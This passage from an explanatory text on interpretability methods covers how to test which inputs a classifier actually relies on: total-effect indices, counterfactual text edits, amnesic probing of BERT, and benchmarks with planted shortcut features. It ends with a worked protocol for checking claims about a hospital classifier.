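The opposite result proves much less, because f2's outputs are perfectly predictable from X1, which f2 never uses, and no pair of cases would reveal this. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue more generally that reproducing a model's output does not show that an explanation reflects how the model reached it, and that inconsistent explanations can reproduce the output equally well.

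### With the ability to run the classifier

Anyone who can submit new cases can tell f1 from f2 by changing X1 without changing X2. But changing one input at a time isn't always enough. The lender's tree still approves the applicant with a guarantor and no missed payments if only one of those advantages is removed, so both must be changed to show that the tree uses them. To test whether a classifier ignores eighteen inputs, a researcher should therefore also change all eighteen together.

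The total-effect index, which comes from research on computer simulations, turns such changes into a score. Borgonovo and colleagues give this formula for input j, where X₋ⱼ is all the other inputs and X′ⱼ is a new value for input j:

τⱼ = ½ × E[(f(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) − f(Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ))²]

For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the index is half the share of cases in which the output changes. It compares outputs with each other without using the correct labels, so it also detects an input that affects the predictions without making them more or less accurate.

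How the program chooses the new value matters as much here as in shuffling. If it draws X′ⱼ independently of the other inputs, the index is zero only if the model doesn't depend on input j, a result that Borgonovo and colleagues credit to Verdinelli and Wasserman. For f1, the index is then 0.25 for X1 and 0 for X2. But drawing independently has the same extrapolation problem as ordinary shuffling. If the program instead draws X′ⱼ from the values that are realistic given the other inputs, the index is zero for both copies in both classifiers.

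Researchers estimate the index from a limited number of changes, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the true value is zero. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen changes affects the output, the true share of changes that would affect it could still be up to about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

### Editing text and pictures

Replacing inputs such as words at random produces nonsense, so researchers instead make pairs of examples that differ as little as possible, as Srikanth and Rudinger did by rewriting premises. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this for BERT and RoBERTa in *UNMASK*. From a collection of sentence pairs for language inference, they selected ten patterns that each go with a particular label.

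For each pattern, the researchers first picked examples that contained it but for which its usual label was wrong. A model that uses the pattern should choose that label too often in these examples. Then a language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the right answer hadn't changed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right answer.

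Removing a pattern clearly lowered the probability of its usual label for nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. In the data, it made the odds of its usual label ten times as high, yet neither model relied on it.

Zero effects are harder to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns that predicted whether a film review was positive, and by their test BERT relied on none of them. They consider this the right result, because such words express what the classifier should detect. But an edit that removes these words and preserves the reviewer's verdict may have to express it in other words, which BERT could use instead. The test could therefore show no effect even if BERT uses the original words. They acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed, and that they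 often removed several patterns at once.

For pictures, researchers can train the classifier on the kinds of changes they will later test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. Its training images include birds with parts missing, so a test image of a bird without wings resembles images the network was trained on. This largely avoids the extrapolation problem, but only for networks trained this way. A network trained only on complete birds might rely on different parts.

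### With access to the inside

If a linear classifier gives an input a weight of exactly zero, or a decision tree never splits on it, inspecting the model proves that it ignores the input. Nonzero weights are harder to interpret. Their size depends on the input's units (a weight per euro is a thousandth of the weight per thousand euros), and an input with a nonzero weight may never affect the label, as the example with weights of 3, 3 and 1 shows.

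Neural networks have too many weights to read in this way, and a concept such as "noun" isn't a single input that someone could change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead remove a concept from the network's internal activity. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from the numbers the network uses to represent a word. They delete the directions in those numbers that the probe used, and repeat this with new probes until no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the network on what remains.

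They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose task was to output the words it had received. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions:

| Concept removed | Probe's accuracy (guessing) | BERT's accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
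| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not reduce performance. The last step of the network therefore does not seem to use it for this task, although earlier layers may have. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing the information lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

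The control matters because deleting 585 random directions alone lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 56.5%. To check whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the missing concept back and retrained its final step. This fully restored accuracy for the broad parts of speech, but for grammatical relations between words accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so that removal must have destroyed other information as well.

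A small effect can also be misleading. Linear probes may miss information stored in a more complicated form. If someone removes a concept from an early layer, later layers may reconstruct it from correlated information or reach the same answer another way. The network could then depend on the concept in normal use and still do well without it.

### Tests with a planted input

To find out which methods can be trusted, researchers plant an input and make sure that the classifier uses it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Accuracy does show what a classifier relies on here, because only the alteration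 predicts the label, so a network that classifies more than 95% of new pictures correctly must be using it.

The random labels are essential. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues gave dogs and birds perfectly matching backgrounds and found that a model could reach high accuracy from the background alone. They concluded that correct attribution scores should point only to the background. Zhou and colleagues later found that the animal alone also gave high accuracy on this dataset. Adebayo and colleagues had therefore inferred claim (c) from claim (a), even though their test was designed to catch wrong explanations.

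Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on their own pictures. Nearly all of the attribution should have gone to the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Attention weights, which some researchers read as a measure of each word's importance, did worse. In beer reviews where only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label, the classifier was over 97% accurate, but these words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

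Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted special words in film reviews and online comments. In some tests one word determined the label, and in others it took two words together or their order. They confirmed that the classifiers used these words: accuracy on new texts with planted words was close to 100%, while classifiers trained on the original texts got 50%. They then checked how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. Averaged over their nine tests, the results were:

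| Method | BERT | LSTM (an older type of text network) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 98% | 61% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 44% | 82% |
| Integrated gradients, with a placeholder word as baseline | 65% | 84% |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered texts | 83% | 85% |

The method that worked best on BERT worked worst on the LSTM. A method that finds a planted input in one network may therefore fail in another, so the test is most useful on a network of the same type as the classifier being studied.

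A method should also avoid flagging inputs that a classifier ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on a small text tag in the picture and others to ignore it. They verified this by adding the tag to pictures and counting how often the output switched to the tag's class. For dog photographs with the tag, they compared the scores from integrated gradients with a map that showed only the tag. The similarity (1 means identical) was 0.79 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 for those that ignored it, so the scores mostly reflected the tag's presence rather than the network's reliance on it.

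Attribution methods also had difficulty detecting a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. In a 200-person study, participants who didn't know about the planted signals did not clearly reject the faulty networks, whichever explanations they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations and presents a more optimistic view of whether some can reveal unknown signals.

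Explanations of single pictures can also miss a feature that the classifier relies on. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training pictures, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. An attribution map of such a mistake can't highlight the patch, because the patch isn't in the picture. Adding the patch and running the network again would show that the network relies on it.

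### A protocol for two inputs out of twenty

Suppose a hospital has a classifier with twenty inputs, and someone claims that two of them, A and B, are decisive. The hospital has 4,000 held-out cases and can run the classifier. It could test the claim as follows:

1. Define "decisive" before looking at any results. For example, replacing the other eighteen inputs must change the output in fewer than 2% of cases, and replacing A or B must change it in far more. Set the margin for equal accuracy now as well, say 4 points, and use an equivalence test.
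2. Retrain on A and B, then on each of the other 189 pairs, and on the eighteen remaining inputs together. If any of these rivals also matches the full classifier, the match for A and B says little about what the classifier uses.
3. Train a model to predict the classifier's outputs from A and B, and count the disagreements.
4. Give each case the eighteen other values of a randomly chosen case, all at once, and keep A and B. Run the original classifier and count the changed outputs.
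5. Do the reverse, replacing A, B and then both, and keeping the rest.

Three imaginary classifiers show why every step is needed. All the inputs are normally distributed with the same spread, and random errors in the labels limit each classifier's accuracy to 65%. P predicts "yes" when A + B is positive. Q also adds the other eighteen inputs, each with a tenth of the weight of A or B. R uses only C + D. In the data for P and Q, all twenty inputs are independent. In the data for R, C has a correlation of 0.95 with A, D has the same correlation with B, and no other pair is correlated.

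| Test | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full classifier | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after retraining on A and B | 65.0% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Outputs that A and B predict correctly | 100% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Outputs changed by replacing the other eighteen | 0% | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| Outputs changed by replacing A and B | 50.0% | 47.4% | 0% |

All three match in accuracy to within 4 points, but the claim is true only of P. Testing rival pairs would give reason to doubt it for R, since C and D reach 65.0%, and two mixed pairs (A with D, and B with C) reach 62.9%. The same test would not show that the claim is false for Q, because no other pair comes close.

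Replacing the eighteen inputs together refutes the claim for both Q and R. With 4,000 cases, the hospital could accept the 2% limit if no more than about 65 outputs changed. It should expect about 520 to change for Q. Replacing the inputs one at a time would have made Q look much better, because replacing any one of the eighteen changes only 3% of outputs. The weaker claim that A and B matter far more to Q than any other input would still be true, since replacing A alone changes 32% of outputs.

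For R, real patients can answer the objection that step 4 creates patients who don't exist, with a high A and a low C. In about 400 of the 4,000 cases, A + B and C + D have opposite signs, and R's output follows C + D every time. If C and D were exact copies of A and B, there would be no such patients. R would then pass steps 2 and 3 with perfect agreement for A and B, and only the altered cases could show that R never uses either input.
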